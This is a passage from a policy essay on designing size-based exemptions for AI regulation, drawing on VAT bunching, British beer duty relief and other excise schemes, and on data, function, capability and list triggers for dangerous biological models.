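Liu, Lockwood and colleagues, in *VAT Notches, Voluntary Registration, and Bunching*, studied nearly a million British companies between 2004 and 2015. A British firm had to register for value-added tax once its yearly sales passed a threshold, which had reached £85,000 by the time the study was published. The researchers found clear bunching below the threshold and some signs that part of the bunching came from firms under-reporting their sales.

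However, 43% of the firms below the threshold had registered anyway. Almost half of those registered below it in 2004–05 were still registered and below it three years later, so most of these registrations were probably deliberate. A registered firm can reclaim the tax on its supplies, and its business customers can reclaim the tax it charges them. Firms that sold mainly to the public and bought few supplies had little to gain from registering, and bunching was strongest among them.

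Some AI developers might also want to be covered. A startup that sells a flaw-finding tool to banks could gain customers by passing an official safety assessment, so it would have little reason to stay below the threshold. This incentive would not apply to a lab that publishes a protein model for free, because it has no customers to reassure.

### What an AI developer would give up to stay small

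A developer that cuts its training compute by 10% may barely worsen its model, whereas a firm that cuts its revenue by 10% gives up a tenth of its sales. Suppose a model's prediction error, which researchers call its loss, is inversely proportional to compute raised to the power 0.05. Using 10% less compute then multiplies the loss by 0.9^(−0.05), an increase of roughly 0.5%. Halving the compute raises the loss by about 3.5%.

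The exponent is only illustrative. It differs between fields and types of model, and a particular skill can change substantially even when average loss changes little. But the calculation shows why developers can easily trim compute. A company that planned a run of 1.1 × 10^26 operations could stop at 10^26 and accept a slightly worse model. At Heim and Koessler's prices, it would save about $7 million, plus the cost of complying with any duties.

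Compute may be even easier to trim in biology, where one small protein model scored about as well as far larger ones.

A threshold based on training cost has the same weakness and others. A developer that owns its chips must assign a price to them, and one that rents from a partner may get a discount that outsiders can't see. Computing also gets cheaper, so a fixed dollar threshold exempts larger and larger training runs. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered a model only if its training exceeded both 10^26 operations and $100 million in cost, so a developer could have avoided coverage by staying below either one.

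Headcount is a poor measure for AI developers because contractors and coding agents can do much of the work. A complicated definition of headcount also causes trouble, as in France, where the labour code counts agency workers and converts part-time staff into full-time equivalents, but the tax form does neither.

The number of users at least measures a model's reach, and a draft AI law by Chinese scholars lists "scale of use" alongside compute and parameters. But a developer that publishes open weights can't count its users, and one capable attacker is enough to cause a catastrophe.

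| Measure | What the developer gives up by trimming it | How it could lower the figure without doing less | Who else holds records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Often very little | Build on earlier models, or leave some runs out of the count | Cloud provider, if the developer rents its chips |
| Training cost | Often very little | Negotiate discounts, or book the cost as general research | Cloud provider and auditors |
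| Revenue | Sales | Delay invoices, or sell through a separate company | Customers, banks and tax authorities |
| Headcount | Staff time | Use contractors, agents or a separate company | Payroll and social security offices |
| Users | Reach and sales | Publish the weights, or let another company run the service | App stores and hosting companies, in part |

Revenue is the hardest of the five measures for a developer to reduce and the easiest for outsiders to check. But it is the least informative about how dangerous a free model is. A drafter can reasonably use revenue to set a company's levy, but it is a poor way to decide whether anyone examines a model.

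### Counting rules that make a threshold harder to avoid

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes four ways a developer could get a more capable model than its official compute count suggests. The developer could fine-tune an existing model, reuse an earlier one (for example by distillation), expand a trained model instead of starting again, or use more computing on each answer after training. The paper proposes a counting rule for each.

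They suggest counting fine-tuning compute once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, because they estimate that performance improves by about 2%, a statistically significant amount, when fine-tuning reaches 14.4%. This would create a new notch at 15%. A developer could train a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and fine-tune it with another 1.3 × 10^25. The total would exceed 10^26, but the fine-tuning would not count because it is just under 15% of the original. Adding up all the runs behind a model is simpler, and the EU AI Act already refers to the "cumulative" compute used for training.

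But adding up every run would also cover the ten-person cyber startup from earlier, because its total would include the 2 × 10^26 operations that another company used to train the base model. A drafter who wants to stop evasion without covering this startup can count only runs by the same developer and its affiliates. A developer could still evade that rule by having a friendly but independent company do the first run, so the rule should also count runs that the developer paid for or commissioned.

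When a model reuses an earlier one, Pistillo and Villalobos would allow for up to a tenfold reduction in training compute, so a model distilled with 2 × 10^25 operations could count as 2 × 10^26. For expanded models, they suggest a reduction of 20% to 76%. They also estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute than usual on each answer can typically replace about 99% of training compute. A regulator could hardly include this last reduction in a count made before release, because customers and downloaders may decide how long a model works on each question.

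These estimates come from experiments designed for other purposes. They also date from early 2025, and training methods have changed a lot since then. Adjusting the count for known shortcuts seems sound, but a law should let officials update the numbers.

Spin-out companies need a different rule. If a company with $480 million in revenue puts its next product in a new company, both could stay below a $500 million threshold. Counting affiliates together, as California does, prevents this if one company controls the other or the same people control both. It fails if the founders give up formal control but the companies still share staff, code and model weights. An anti-splitting test would treat the two as one developer if they share these things and have no good commercial reason to be separate. Regulators should look mainly at what the companies share, since motives are hard to prove.

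The same test would work badly for a university, whose labs share buildings, computers and a payroll office without working on the same models. It makes more sense to combine university labs only when they contribute to the same model.

Look-back periods stop a developer from escaping its duties by briefly dipping below the threshold. British firms had to register for VAT if their sales over the previous 12 months exceeded the threshold, or if they expected to pass it within the next 30 days. France instead used look-back periods to delay duties. These used to begin after a firm had spent at least 12 months of the previous three years above the threshold, but since a 2019 reform some apply only after five consecutive years. The longer wait spares firms that grow temporarily, but an AI developer could release several generations of models in that time.

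Averaging revenue can also leave a developer exempt after it has outgrown the threshold. A startup with revenues of $50 million, $250 million and $900 million in three successive years averages $400 million, so a rule with a $500 million threshold would still exempt it. A better rule for fast-growing companies would cover a developer as soon as it crosses the threshold and keep it covered for, say, three years, even if its revenue falls.

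None of these rules helps if the developer reports a false figure and nobody checks it. French officials already had payroll records that would have exposed the under-reporting, and Askenazy and colleagues recommend that they use such data routinely. For AI, the closest equivalents are cloud providers' bills and records of chip purchases.

### Which developers could bunch

Most small developers are so far below current thresholds that they do not need to change their behaviour to stay under them. Even the largest specialised biological models with compute estimates are well below California's threshold and the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The developers that could realistically choose to stay below a threshold are companies that train general models near 10^25 or 10^26 operations, or whose revenue is close to $500 million.

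This would change if legislators lowered the threshold to reach biological models, as the 2023 US order did. A threshold of 10^21 operations, a hundred times lower than the order's, would put many more labs near the line, and they could trim a training run to stay below it with little sacrifice. Using a low compute threshold to cover small developers therefore makes them more likely to bunch below it.

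The evidence of bunching in this section comes from taxpayers and ordinary firms, so the expectation that AI developers will bunch rests on that evidence and on developers' incentives. Pistillo and Villalobos describe their four techniques as potential loopholes, but they do not show that a company used one to escape a law. The usual method would also have struggled to detect bunching at the end of 2024, because only about 20 models were above 10^25 operations and none was known to be above 10^26, which is too few to fit a reliable curve. A regulator would need more direct evidence, such as internal plans that show a company cutting a training run to stay below the threshold.

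### Three shapes for the same levy

Suppose a levy takes 5% of revenue and developers with revenue up to $10 million are exempt. A legislator could design it in three ways:

- Notch: above $10 million, the developer pays 5% of all its revenue.
- Kink: it pays 5% only on the revenue above $10 million.
- Taper: it pays 5% of all its revenue minus a discount, which falls steadily from 100% at $10 million to zero at $20 million.

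The table shows the yearly profit left after the levy for a developer with a 20% margin, in millions of dollars.

| Revenue | Profit before levy | After notch | After kink | After taper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 12 | 2.40 | 1.80 | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 15 | 3.00 | 2.25 | 2.75 | 2.63 |
| 20 | 4.00 | 3.00 | 3.50 | 3.00 |
| 30 | 6.00 | 4.50 | 5.00 | 4.50 |

Under the notch, a developer that grows from $10 million to $12 million loses $200,000 of profit. Under the kink and the taper, this growth always raises profit. The kink costs the government $500,000 a year for every developer above $10 million, because even the largest company pays nothing on its first $10 million. Under the taper, developers above $20 million get no relief.

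The taper can still discourage developers with thin margins from growing. The levy on each extra dollar of revenue rises from 5 cents at $10 million to 15 cents just below $20 million. A developer with a 12% margin earns 12 cents on that dollar before the levy, so its profit falls as its revenue grows from $17 million to $20 million. If the taper ended at $40 million instead, the levy on each extra dollar would never exceed 11.7 cents.

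Tax data from Pakistan provide some evidence that replacing notches with kinks reduces bunching. In 2008 the government let wage earners choose between the old income tax schedule and one with kinks. Kleven and Waseem found that bunching disappeared where the reform removed a notch, and that the new kinks produced little or none.

However, making the levy rise smoothly doesn't remove the jump in paperwork at the threshold. In Finland, many firms bunch below a VAT threshold of only €10,000 in sales. Harju, Matikka and Rauhanen (2019), in *Compliance costs vs. tax incentives*, used changes in the tax rate and the reporting rules to find out why, and concluded that the cause was the burden of filing and understanding the tax. According to *VAT turnover threshold keeps firms small*, a summary by the Finnish research institute VATT, even large changes in the tax had no effect on the bunching,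 and neither did a relief scheme introduced in 2004. An earlier version of the study, *The Effects of Size-Based Regulation on Small Firms*, found no explicit evidence of avoidance or evasion, so these firms probably stayed below the threshold by doing less business.

If every developer above $10 million in the example also had to file a return that cost $50,000 to prepare, the notch would come back. At a 20% margin, a developer that crossed the line would need $250,000 of revenue above it to recover that cost, or slightly more once the levy is included. A short return that cost $5,000 would reduce this to about $25,000.

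Legislators can partly smooth a safety duty by dividing it. They could introduce four duties costing $500,000 each, at $500 million, $600 million, $700 million and $800 million in revenue, instead of a single $2 million duty at $500 million. At a 20% margin, each would create a band of $2.5 million instead of a single band of $10 million. This works for duties that are useful separately, such as reporting incidents and publishing a risk policy, but not for a hazard assessment, because a quarter of an assessment could miss the one ability that makes a model dangerous.

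## Learning from excise relief for small producers

Small British breweries have paid a reduced rate of beer duty since 2002. Brewers and officials have argued ever since about the size at which a brewery should lose the relief and how quickly the relief should shrink as a brewery grows. Anyone drafting an AI levy with relief for small developers would face the same choices. Beer duty is an excise, a tax on a particular product that the maker usually pays by quantity. It resembles a corrective levy more than income tax does, because alcohol harms people other than the drinker.

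### The beer formula

Small Brewers Relief began in June 2002. Ministers wanted to offset small breweries' higher production costs and help them compete for sales to pubs. According to HM Treasury's *Small Brewers Relief* (2021), a brewery's share of the normal duty depended on P, its output in the previous calendar year in hectolitres (hL; one is 100 litres, or 176 pints):

- up to 5,000 hL: 50%
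- 5,000 to 30,000 hL: (P − 2,500) / P
- 30,000 to 60,000 hL: (P − 2,500 + 0.0833 × (P − 30,000)) / P
- 60,000 hL or more: 100%

Under the second line, every brewery in that range saved the full duty on 2,500 hL, whatever its output. The third line gradually removed that saving. The table applies the formula to a brewery with steady output making beer of average strength (4.2% alcohol), at the 2020 duty of £80.14 per hL.

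| Yearly output (hL) | Share of normal duty | Duty per year | Duty on one more hL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,900 | 50% | £196,300 | £40 |
| 5,100 | 51% | £208,400 | £80 |
| 10,000 | 75% | £601,000 | £80 |
| 40,000 | 95.8% | £3.07 million | £87 |

Brewers paid twice as much duty on each hectolitre above 5,000 hL as on each one below it, so their total bill rose faster past the threshold but did not jump. This made the threshold a kink, although the minister responsible called it a "cliff edge" in an August 2020 letter to the small brewers' trade association (Badenoch (2020), *Letter from Exchequer Secretary to the Treasury Kemi Badenoch MP to SIBA*).

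The scheme once had a notch at a higher level of output. Until June 2004, the relief stopped completely at 30,000 hL, so one extra hectolitre cost a brewery about £128,000. Brewers complained, and the government added the third line of the formula to remove the jump. France had a much larger notch. It halved the duty for breweries making up to 200,000 hL, so one extra hectolitre cost a brewery €3.2 million.

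### Why growth past the kink could lose money

A kink can still make growth unprofitable if the tax is large compared with the profit on each sale. HM Treasury fitted a curve to brewers' reported production costs. On that curve, the last hectolitre below the threshold cost about £140 to make, including duty, and the first one above it cost about £180. A small brewery could typically sell a hectolitre for £158.

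On the same figures, a brewery that grew from 5,000 to 8,000 hL would earn about £58,000 less profit a year. If the half rate continued, it would earn about £62,000 more. These are rough averages because costs vary a lot between breweries, but one brewer reported less profit at around 8,000 hL than at 5,000.

A drafter therefore can't assume that a kink is harmless. In the last section's example, growth past the kink was still profitable because the levy was 5% of revenue, below the developer's 20% margin. A 25% levy would make that growth unprofitable, even with no jump in the total bill.

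The value of the relief also rose because it was a percentage of the duty. Between 2002 and 2020 the duty rose by 60%, and the relief on each hectolitre rose with it. Brewers' prices before duty had risen by only 37% by 2019. A percentage discount on an AI levy would have the same fault. If legislators doubled the levy's rate because they thought the models had become more dangerous, they would also double the discount, even though a small lab's paperwork would cost no more. A fixed sum, adjusted only for rises in compliance costs, would avoid this.

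### The missing bunch of breweries

In early 2019 officials surveyed brewers and received 335 valid responses. Among those making less than 5,000 hL, 74% were happy with the scheme, compared with 16% of those making between 5,000 and 60,000 hL. One brewer reported keeping output just below 5,000 hL, although it had the capacity to make 6,000. Another had grown to 10,000 hL but called the extra duty "truly brutal".

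The production data show no clear sign of breweries bunching just below 5,000 hL, despite these strong incentives. HMRC, the tax authority, counted 35 breweries making between 4,001 and 5,000 hL in 2019. Another 85 made between 5,001 and 10,000 hL, an average of 17 for each 1,000 hL band. The band just below the threshold therefore held about twice as many breweries as the average band above it, but the ratio was also about two in 2002, when the relief began (nine breweries, compared with an average of 4.4). HMRC also looked for bunching in 2015 and found none.

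A small spike might not show up in the data. HMRC estimated output from duty returns and counted each brewing site separately, even if several belonged to one firm. The bands are also 1,000 hL wide, so five breweries at 4,950 hL would not stand out. A brewery that stopped at 3,500 hL because it saw no point in buying bigger tanks would not stand out either. The figures rule out a large cluster of breweries at the threshold, but they can't show that the kink did no damage.

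It is also hard to tell how much the relief helped. The number of British brewers rose from about 450 in 2001 to 1,900 in 2020, but the growth had started more than a decade before the relief. Between 2010 and 2019, the number of spirits producers in England rose from 23 to 228 without any such relief. HM Treasury concluded that the relief had probably contributed to the growth of small brewing, though other causes may have taken over later.

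The economists Geoff Pugh, David Tyrrall and John Wyld found that new breweries opened faster after 2002 but were no more likely to survive. They inferred that the relief had not made small breweries more profitable. Their earlier modelling suggested that profits would not rise because new breweries would enter the market and distributors could then bargain down the price of beer. Their study had no comparison group, so it is suggestive at best. If they are right, a relief mainly increases the number of small producers. That gives beer drinkers more choice, but a similar relief for AI could lead to more developers, some with dangerous models.

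### From 5,000 hectolitres to 2,500

In July 2020 the government announced that it would start withdrawing the relief at 2,100 hL instead of 5,000. Badenoch argued that production costs fell steeply up to about 1,000 hL and only slowly after that, so the economics of brewing did not justify a threshold of 5,000. She added that more than 80% of brewers made less than 2,100 hL and would lose nothing, and that starting earlier would make the withdrawal more gradual by spreading it over more output.

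Many small brewers were angry. Their trade association, the Society of Independent Brewers (SIBA), saw no economic, political or moral reason to take relief from anyone making less than 5,000 hL. HM Treasury's *Small Brewers Relief Technical consultation response* (2021) quotes a brewer who warned that the change would hurt at least 150 small breweries and discourage smaller ones from expanding. The figure of 150 is plausible, since HMRC counted 180 breweries making between 2,001 and 5,000 hL in 2019.

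Pugh and Tyrrall raised a different objection in a paper that SIBA attached to its own response. Their cost figures were similar to the government's, with breweries just above 5,000 hL facing higher costs, including duty, than those at about 2,500 hL. But they thought the surveys varied too much to support a major change of policy. They also questioned the aim of the change, because they thought the relief should help small breweries start and develop and didn't need to even out costs between breweries of every size. On that view, any clustering of breweries below 5,000 hL might mean that the policy had worked.

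The point about the data is fair for exact thresholds but weaker against the general pattern, because several separate studies found that costs including duty rose once output passed 5,000 hL. The aim of the relief is harder to settle with evidence, but anyone drafting AI rules should decide it first because it determines how large the relief should be. If the aim is to offset the cost of compliance, officials can measure that cost and limit the relief to it, whereas relief meant to increase the number of small labs has no natural limit.

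In November 2021 the government published a compromise. The withdrawal would start at 2,500 hL and use marginal bands. As with income tax brackets, each rate would apply only to the output within its band. A brewery would pay 50% of the normal duty on its first 2,500 hL, 55% on the next 2,500, 75% on the next 5,000 and 85% on the 10,000 after that. The last of the relief would disappear at 100,000 hL.

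| Yearly output (hL) | Duty under old formula | Duty under 2021 proposal | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,900 | £196,300 | £206,000 | £9,600 more |
| 5,100 | £208,400 | £216,400 | £8,000 more |
| 10,000 | £601,000 | £510,900 | £90,200 less |

Officials considered smoother mathematical curves, which had some technical advantages, but rejected them as too complex and hard to interpret. A straight-line taper looked worse than the existing scheme because it gave its largest payments to medium-sized breweries and, at higher levels of output, charged up to about one and a half times the normal duty on each extra hectolitre. Of the designs the government considered, marginal bands would be the easiest for an AI levy to copy, since a startup could work out its bill with a calculator and would never face a sudden jump in it.

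### Mergers, splitting and what counts as output

Two breweries that each made 5,000 hL paid half the normal duty. If they merged, their combined output of 10,000 hL immediately put them on 75%, which cost them about £200,000 a year. The government proposed a three-year grace period. The merged brewery would pay the larger partner's rate in the first year, then move a third of the way to its full rate in the second year and two-thirds in the third. In this example, its rate would be 50%, 58% and 67% over the three years, then 75% from the fourth.

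The grace period applied only if both partners had qualified for relief before the merger. Without that condition, a multinational could buy a tiny brewery and sell millions of hectolitres through it at the lower rate. An AI levy could use the same grace period and condition. A safety duty should not have a grace period, because the merged developer could release a dangerous model during that period.

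The rules were also meant to stop large brewers from posing as small ones. Breweries in a group had to add their output together. If one brewer made beer in another's brewery, the law treated the two as cooperating and combined their output as well. Beer that a brewery made under licence for someone else counted towards its size but earned no relief.

Brewers complained that these rules were vague and asked whether sharing a director or brewing one beer together would count as cooperation. The government refused to give detailed guidance, partly because brewers trying to avoid duty could rely on it in court. Withholding guidance makes the duty harder to avoid, but it leaves honest firms uncertain. AI developers often collaborate, so they would need at least a few clear examples of what does not count as cooperation.

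Some brewers wanted exports left out of the count. Trade law requires Britain to treat imported beer like domestic beer, so a foreign brewery could have claimed the same exclusion. A brewery that sold little at home could then have shipped millions of hectolitres to Britain at the reduced rate. Counting only an AI developer's domestic sales or users could be a similar mistake, since a very large foreign company might look small.

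Basing each year's duty rate on the previous year's output created another loophole. A brewery that made 7,500 hL every year would pay the equivalent of full duty on 10,000 hL over two years. If it alternated between 5,000 and 10,000 hL, it would make the same amount of beer but pay the equivalent of full duty on only 8,750 hL, saving about £100,000, because the lower rate based on its small years would apply to its large ones. HM Treasury acknowledged that this kind of avoidance was possible. It would be easy for an AI developer that does one big training run every other year, so an AI levy should use the current year's figures.

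### The 2023 relief and its evaluation

In August 2023, Small Producer Relief replaced the beer scheme. It covers beer, cider and other drinks if they contain less than 8.5% alcohol and the producer does not make them under licence. The premises must produce less than 4,500 hL of pure alcohol a year, according to the UK government's *Alcohol Duty uprating*. That is the amount of alcohol in 100,000 hL of beer at 4.5%.

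Measuring size in pure alcohol fixed two faults. A producer can no longer look small by dividing its output between beer and cider. The old limits also did not depend on strength, so a brewery got more relief if it made stronger, more harmful beer. A brewery making 5,000 hL saved £190,800 if its beer contained 4% alcohol and £286,200 if it contained 6%.

Since 2023 the duty itself has also followed strength more closely, which seems to have changed what people drink. Alcohol Change UK's *Evaluation of Alcohol Duty Reforms* (2026), a charity's submission to the official review, reports that some beer and wine makers have reduced the strength of their products. Logan's *Alcohol Duty Review Evaluation* (2026) estimates that the switch to weaker beer removes 150 to 200 million units of alcohol a year. Officials can achieve this because they can measure alcohol in a laboratory and one hectolitre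 of it is much like another, but nobody has a comparable measure of the danger in an AI model.

There is less evidence on whether the new relief helps small producers. Logan, writing for the consultancy Oxford Economics in February 2026, thought it too early to tell whether the number of small wine and spirits producers had grown. In April the UK government's *Evaluation of Alcohol Duty Reforms* (2026) set out plans for an official review. The review would also assess whether the smoother withdrawal of relief had removed barriers to growth.

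The official report came out on 28 October 2026, according to RecoupIQ's *2027 duty planning gets fresh evidence today* (2026). It found the reforms a success, according to *October 2026* (2026), the monthly bulletin of the Institute of Alcohol Studies, which works to reduce alcohol harm. This is weak evidence for the small-producer relief in particular, because the review also covered lower-strength drinks, a draught beer discount and simpler paperwork, and the departments that ran it were judging their own reform. On the day the report came out, the government announced £10 million of duty relief for about 2,000 small brewers and cider makers (Fraser (2026), *Healey confirms alcohol duty rise alongside £10m relief for small brewers*), an average of £5,000 each.

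### Makers the tax office cannot see

The review also lacked a count of the wine producers that claimed the relief. When a member of parliament asked why HMRC did not know this number, the minister explained in a written answer, *Alcoholic Drinks* (Tomlinson, 2026), that HMRC knows how much drink the relief covers but can't accurately link that amount to a number of producers. HMRC does not approve producers for the relief, so it has no list of them.

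Small cider makers are even harder to track. According to HM Treasury in 2021, anyone making less than 70 hL of cider a year (about 12,000 pints) paid no duty and did not have to register with HMRC, even if they sold the cider. Duty records therefore can't show how many such makers exist, how much they produce, or whether some keep their output just below 70 hL. Local councils may know some of them as food businesses, but that doesn't help anyone evaluating the tax rule.

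The beer scheme was much easier to study because even the smallest brewery paid half the duty and filed returns, so HMRC could count 1,440 breweries making 1,000 hL or less and look for bunching at 5,000 hL. Several small breweries asked for a complete exemption like the one for cider makers. With one, the government would have lost its records of the smallest producers.

The loss of information hardly matters for cider, since 12,000 pints can do only limited harm. If an AI law copied the cider rule, officials would not know how many exempt labs exist, let alone which ones work on dangerous viruses. They would also lack the evidence to tell whether the exemption was a mistake. An exemption from payment need not cause this problem if those exempted still have to register.

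### Guns, soft drinks and wine

Small US gunmakers have an exemption of this kind. Federal law taxes pistols and revolvers at 10% of the price and other firearms at 11%, but section 4182 of the Internal Revenue Code exempts anyone who makes or imports fewer than 50 guns in a calendar year. Companies under common control count as one. The exemption is a notch, so a maker of $1,000 rifles owes nothing on 49 of them but $5,500 on 50. It applies only to the tax, and a person who makes guns for sale still needs a federal licence. Licensed makers must report each year how many guns they produced, so the government knows who the small makers are and can inspect them.

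Britain's Soft Drinks Industry Levy, which began in 2018, exempts producers of less than a million litres of taxable drinks a year. This exemption also creates a notch, because at the original top rate of 24p a litre, a firm that reached a million litres of its sweetest drinks would go from owing nothing to owing about £240,000 a year. The levy charges more for sugary drinks to encourage producers to use less sugar. Exempt producers don't have this incentive, although their drinks are just as sweet. Similarly, a levy that charged less for safer AI models would give exempt developers no incentive to make their models safer.

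Australia refunds part of its wine tax instead of exempting small producers. The tax is 29% of the wholesale value, and in 2018 the government set the maximum refund at A$350,000 a year. A producer could recover the tax on about A$1.2 million of sales and paid the full rate only on sales above that, so the threshold is a kink. Large producers can claim the refund too.

Australia's refund also gives owners a reason to split a winery into several companies and claim for each, so associated producers must share one maximum refund. The 2018 reform required a producer to own at least 85% of the grapes throughout winemaking, which stops firms from claiming on wine that is mostly someone else's. An AI levy that refunded a fixed sum to each developer would need similar rules, particularly for companies that make small changes to another developer's model.

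### Where the comparison with beer fails

A small brewer's pint does about as much harm as a large brewer's pint of the same strength. A brewery that makes 4,900 hL a year sells at most about 860,000 pints, so its size limits the harm it can do. If it passed all its tax relief on to customers, each pint would be about 23p cheaper. Some people would drink a little more, and others would switch from a large brewer's beer, which would hardly change the total harm. The relief therefore costs the public some money and reduces safety very little.

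Even the US gun exemption limits output, because a manufacturer that makes 50 or more guns in a year loses it. Counting all of a producer's output works for beer because customers can't use the beer they buy to make more. But other people can copy a model with open weights as many times as they like without adding to its developer's revenue, headcount or training compute.

Beer relief was also only a tax discount, and it did not exempt small breweries from food safety law. It is therefore a useful model for how to charge an AI levy, including its bands and merger rules, but not a precedent for letting small labs publish models that nobody has checked.

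## Removing the exemption for the most dangerous models

Under a hazard override, small developers stay exempt unless their model is dangerous. A ten-person lab that models washing-powder enzymes would keep its exemption, but a lab of the same size whose model predicts how a pandemic virus could escape immunity would lose it.

A test for danger can be worth having even if it is often wrong. In the earlier example, five of 1,000 small developers have dangerous models, and a rule costs each covered developer $50,000. If a test catches four of the five and wrongly flags 2% of the others, or about 20 developers, the rule costs $1.2 million, compared with $50 million for covering everyone. Five in six of the flagged developers are harmless, and one dangerous developer stays exempt, but this is still much better than exempting or covering all 1,000.

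The override should restore safety duties as well as the tax, because a hazard assessment before release could change what the lab publishes, while a small levy on training costs would not.

### Four possible triggers

Drafters can define a dangerous model by its training data, its intended function, the abilities it shows in tests, or its presence on an official list.

| Trigger | Who applies it | What it costs | How it fails |
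|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The lab classifies its data and a committee checks | A form for most labs, a review for a few | Misses models that become dangerous without the listed data |
| Intended function | The developer declares it and the regulator checks a sample | Very little | The developer describes a dual-use tool by its harmless use |
| Measured capability | A specialist evaluator | Possibly more than training the model | Biology has few agreed tests, and further training can add abilities |
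| Named list | A government panel or research institute | Expert time, usually at public expense | New, renamed and rebuilt tools escape until someone assesses them |

### Training data and the Biosecurity Data Levels

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal for a data trigger. It sorts biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), according to how much each type could help an AI model learn dangerous abilities. The name is similar to laboratory biosafety levels, but the two systems are unrelated. The table simplifies the tiers and the controls.

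| Tier | Data | Access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Everything not listed below | Open to anyone |
| BDL-1 | Genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect humans, animals, plants and other complex organisms | Users need an account, and the provider logs and limits downloads |
| BDL-2 | Data that link animal viruses to traits such as the ability to jump between species | The provider also verifies who each user is |
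| BDL-3 | Data that link human viruses to traits such as transmissibility or resistance to vaccines | The provider approves each use, inside a secure computing environment |
| BDL-4 | Data on altered viruses that spread better, cause worse disease or evade immunity better than known natural strains | The provider screens users in advance and monitors them most closely, in the same kind of environment |

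In this kind of secure environment, researchers send their code to the data and take away only results that someone has checked. Britain's OpenSAFELY already handles health records this way. For the most hazardous data, Bloomfield and colleagues would also bar researchers from exporting the weights of any model they train there.

The case for controlling data rests on experiments with two models. EvolutionaryScale trained ESM3 with and without viral proteins, and the version without them did noticeably worse on tasks involving viruses. Evo 2, whose developers left viruses that infect complex organisms out of its training data, performed poorly on human viruses. Jassi Pannu, who worked on Evo 2 and co-authored the BDL proposal, called this performance effectively random in *Bioinfohazards*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Data linking a virus's genes to its behaviour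 are also expensive to produce and require laboratory skill, so fewer people can supply them than can train a model. Moritz Hanke, another co-author of the proposal, argued in Iraola Iribarren (2026), *Experts warn open access bio-data could help AI design dangerous pathogens*, that limiting access to such data is among the most promising options when developers worldwide publish their models' weights.

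Pannu guessed that about 99% of biological data would fall in BDL-0 and that the strictest controls would affect perhaps dozens of laboratories or fewer. Some of these specialised virology labs probably restrict their data already. The proposal's supporters therefore expect most research to go on as before. But nobody tracks these datasets, and Pannu stressed that the figures are guesses. The laboratory estimate also covers only labs that produce the data. The number of developers that train models on the data matters more for an exemption, and it is also unknown.

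The proposal has no exemption for small labs, and its rules would apply to both privately funded scientists and government grantees. A legislator who wants to keep a size exemption could use the proposal's tiers to limit it, so that any developer that trains or fine-tunes a model on BDL-3 or BDL-4 data loses the exemption. The regulator could then use the data provider's access logs to identify which labs to look at, much as payroll records revealed which French firms under-reported their staff.

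The logs would be incomplete, because the proposal covers only newly created data. A lab could train on hazardous data already on the internet and leave no record with any provider. The override could still legally apply to that lab, but the regulator would depend on the lab to report honestly.

A data trigger also depends on models needing dangerous data to acquire dangerous abilities. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* expects biological tools to keep relying on large datasets. But Bloomfield and colleagues point out that several models already predict from sequences alone how well a virus will thrive. If models generalise well enough from BDL-1 data, a trigger set at BDL-3 will miss them, and the tiers will need revision. The tiers also cover only viruses, so they would not flag a protein design model that could help someone make a toxin.

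### Function, tests and lists

A trigger based on the model's function would be much less work for the developer, who only has to state what the model is for. The Frontier Model Forum makes a usable distinction in its work on biological tools. It focuses on tools that materially help to design, engineer or optimise biology, or to plan experiments, and gives less attention to many defensive and analytic tools, such as those for quality control.

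Some of the most worrying tools could fall on the wrong side of this line. Several of the tools that RAND rated Red predict immune escape, and a vaccine designer would call such a model an analytic tool. A drafter should therefore ask whether a model can readily perform specific, named functions, instead of accepting the developer's stated purpose.

NTI's January 2026 framework uses both a model's function and its data to place it in one of four risk levels (*Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance*, 2026). A model that predicts which proteins interact could be very low risk, while one trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with data on their behaviour would be high risk. The checks on users increase with risk, from none to documentation of each project and oversight by the user's institution.

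RAND's *Developing a Risk-Scoring Tool for Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Design* (2026) offers a more formal method for assessing the risks of using AI to modify selected abilities of viruses. Scoring suits an override better than a general impression of danger, because two assessors can compare their reasoning and a legislator can set a cut-off. But the method covers only particular changes to viruses, so a drafter would need another method for toxins or bacteria. A cut-off also creates its own notch, because if developers score themselves, those just above the line will be tempted to adjust their answers.

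Measured capability is the most direct trigger because it depends on what the model can do, but it is also the hardest to apply. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many tasks in these benchmarks no longer provide useful information, although some hard ones still separate stronger models from weaker ones. Their study concerns the largest general models. A protein design tool can't answer written questions about biology, so it would need different tests.

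A model that passes a test can also become dangerous after further training. Some of the BDL proposal's co-authors fine-tuned Evo 2 on the human viruses that its developers had left out of its training data, and it became better at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus escape immunity. An evaluator who tested only the published version would have missed this. *The time window before biological AI spreads* therefore recommends that evaluations allow for the abilities a model could plausibly gain from more data.

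A list of named models is the easiest trigger for a small lab to understand, since its model is either on the list or not. RAND's planned observatory of biological tools could support such a list. The plan includes automated searches for new tools and a language model to sort them for expert review. RAND says the accompanying calculator for developers will not serve as a safety certificate, so a law should not let a lab keep its exemption just because the calculator gave its model a low score.

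A list could become outdated quickly. The index behind the observatory scored only about 5% of the tools its team found, and AI agents can cheaply rebuild some published tools. A list of names would not cover a rebuilt copy unless the law extended to models that do substantially the same thing. The law would also have to specify whether a listing covers fine-tuned versions. If officials listed a base model as popular as ESM-2 and covered every version built on it, the developers of dozens of models, many of them probably harmless, would lose the exemption.

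The four triggers work best together. Every small developer can answer a few questions about data and function at little cost. Evaluators can then test only the models flagged by those answers, and officials can use the list to cover a dangerous model that the questions missed.

### Exemptions for nerve agents and toxins

Laws on dangerous materials have long exempted small amounts. The Chemical Weapons Convention lists the most dangerous chemicals, such as nerve agents, in its Schedule 1. A laboratory that makes less than 100 grams of them a year in total, for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes, doesn't have to declare the work or accept inspections. A facility that makes more needs its government's approval and can make at most 10 kilograms a year. In the United States, facilities that make more than 100 grams report each year how much they made, consumed and had left, and which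 ingredients they used.

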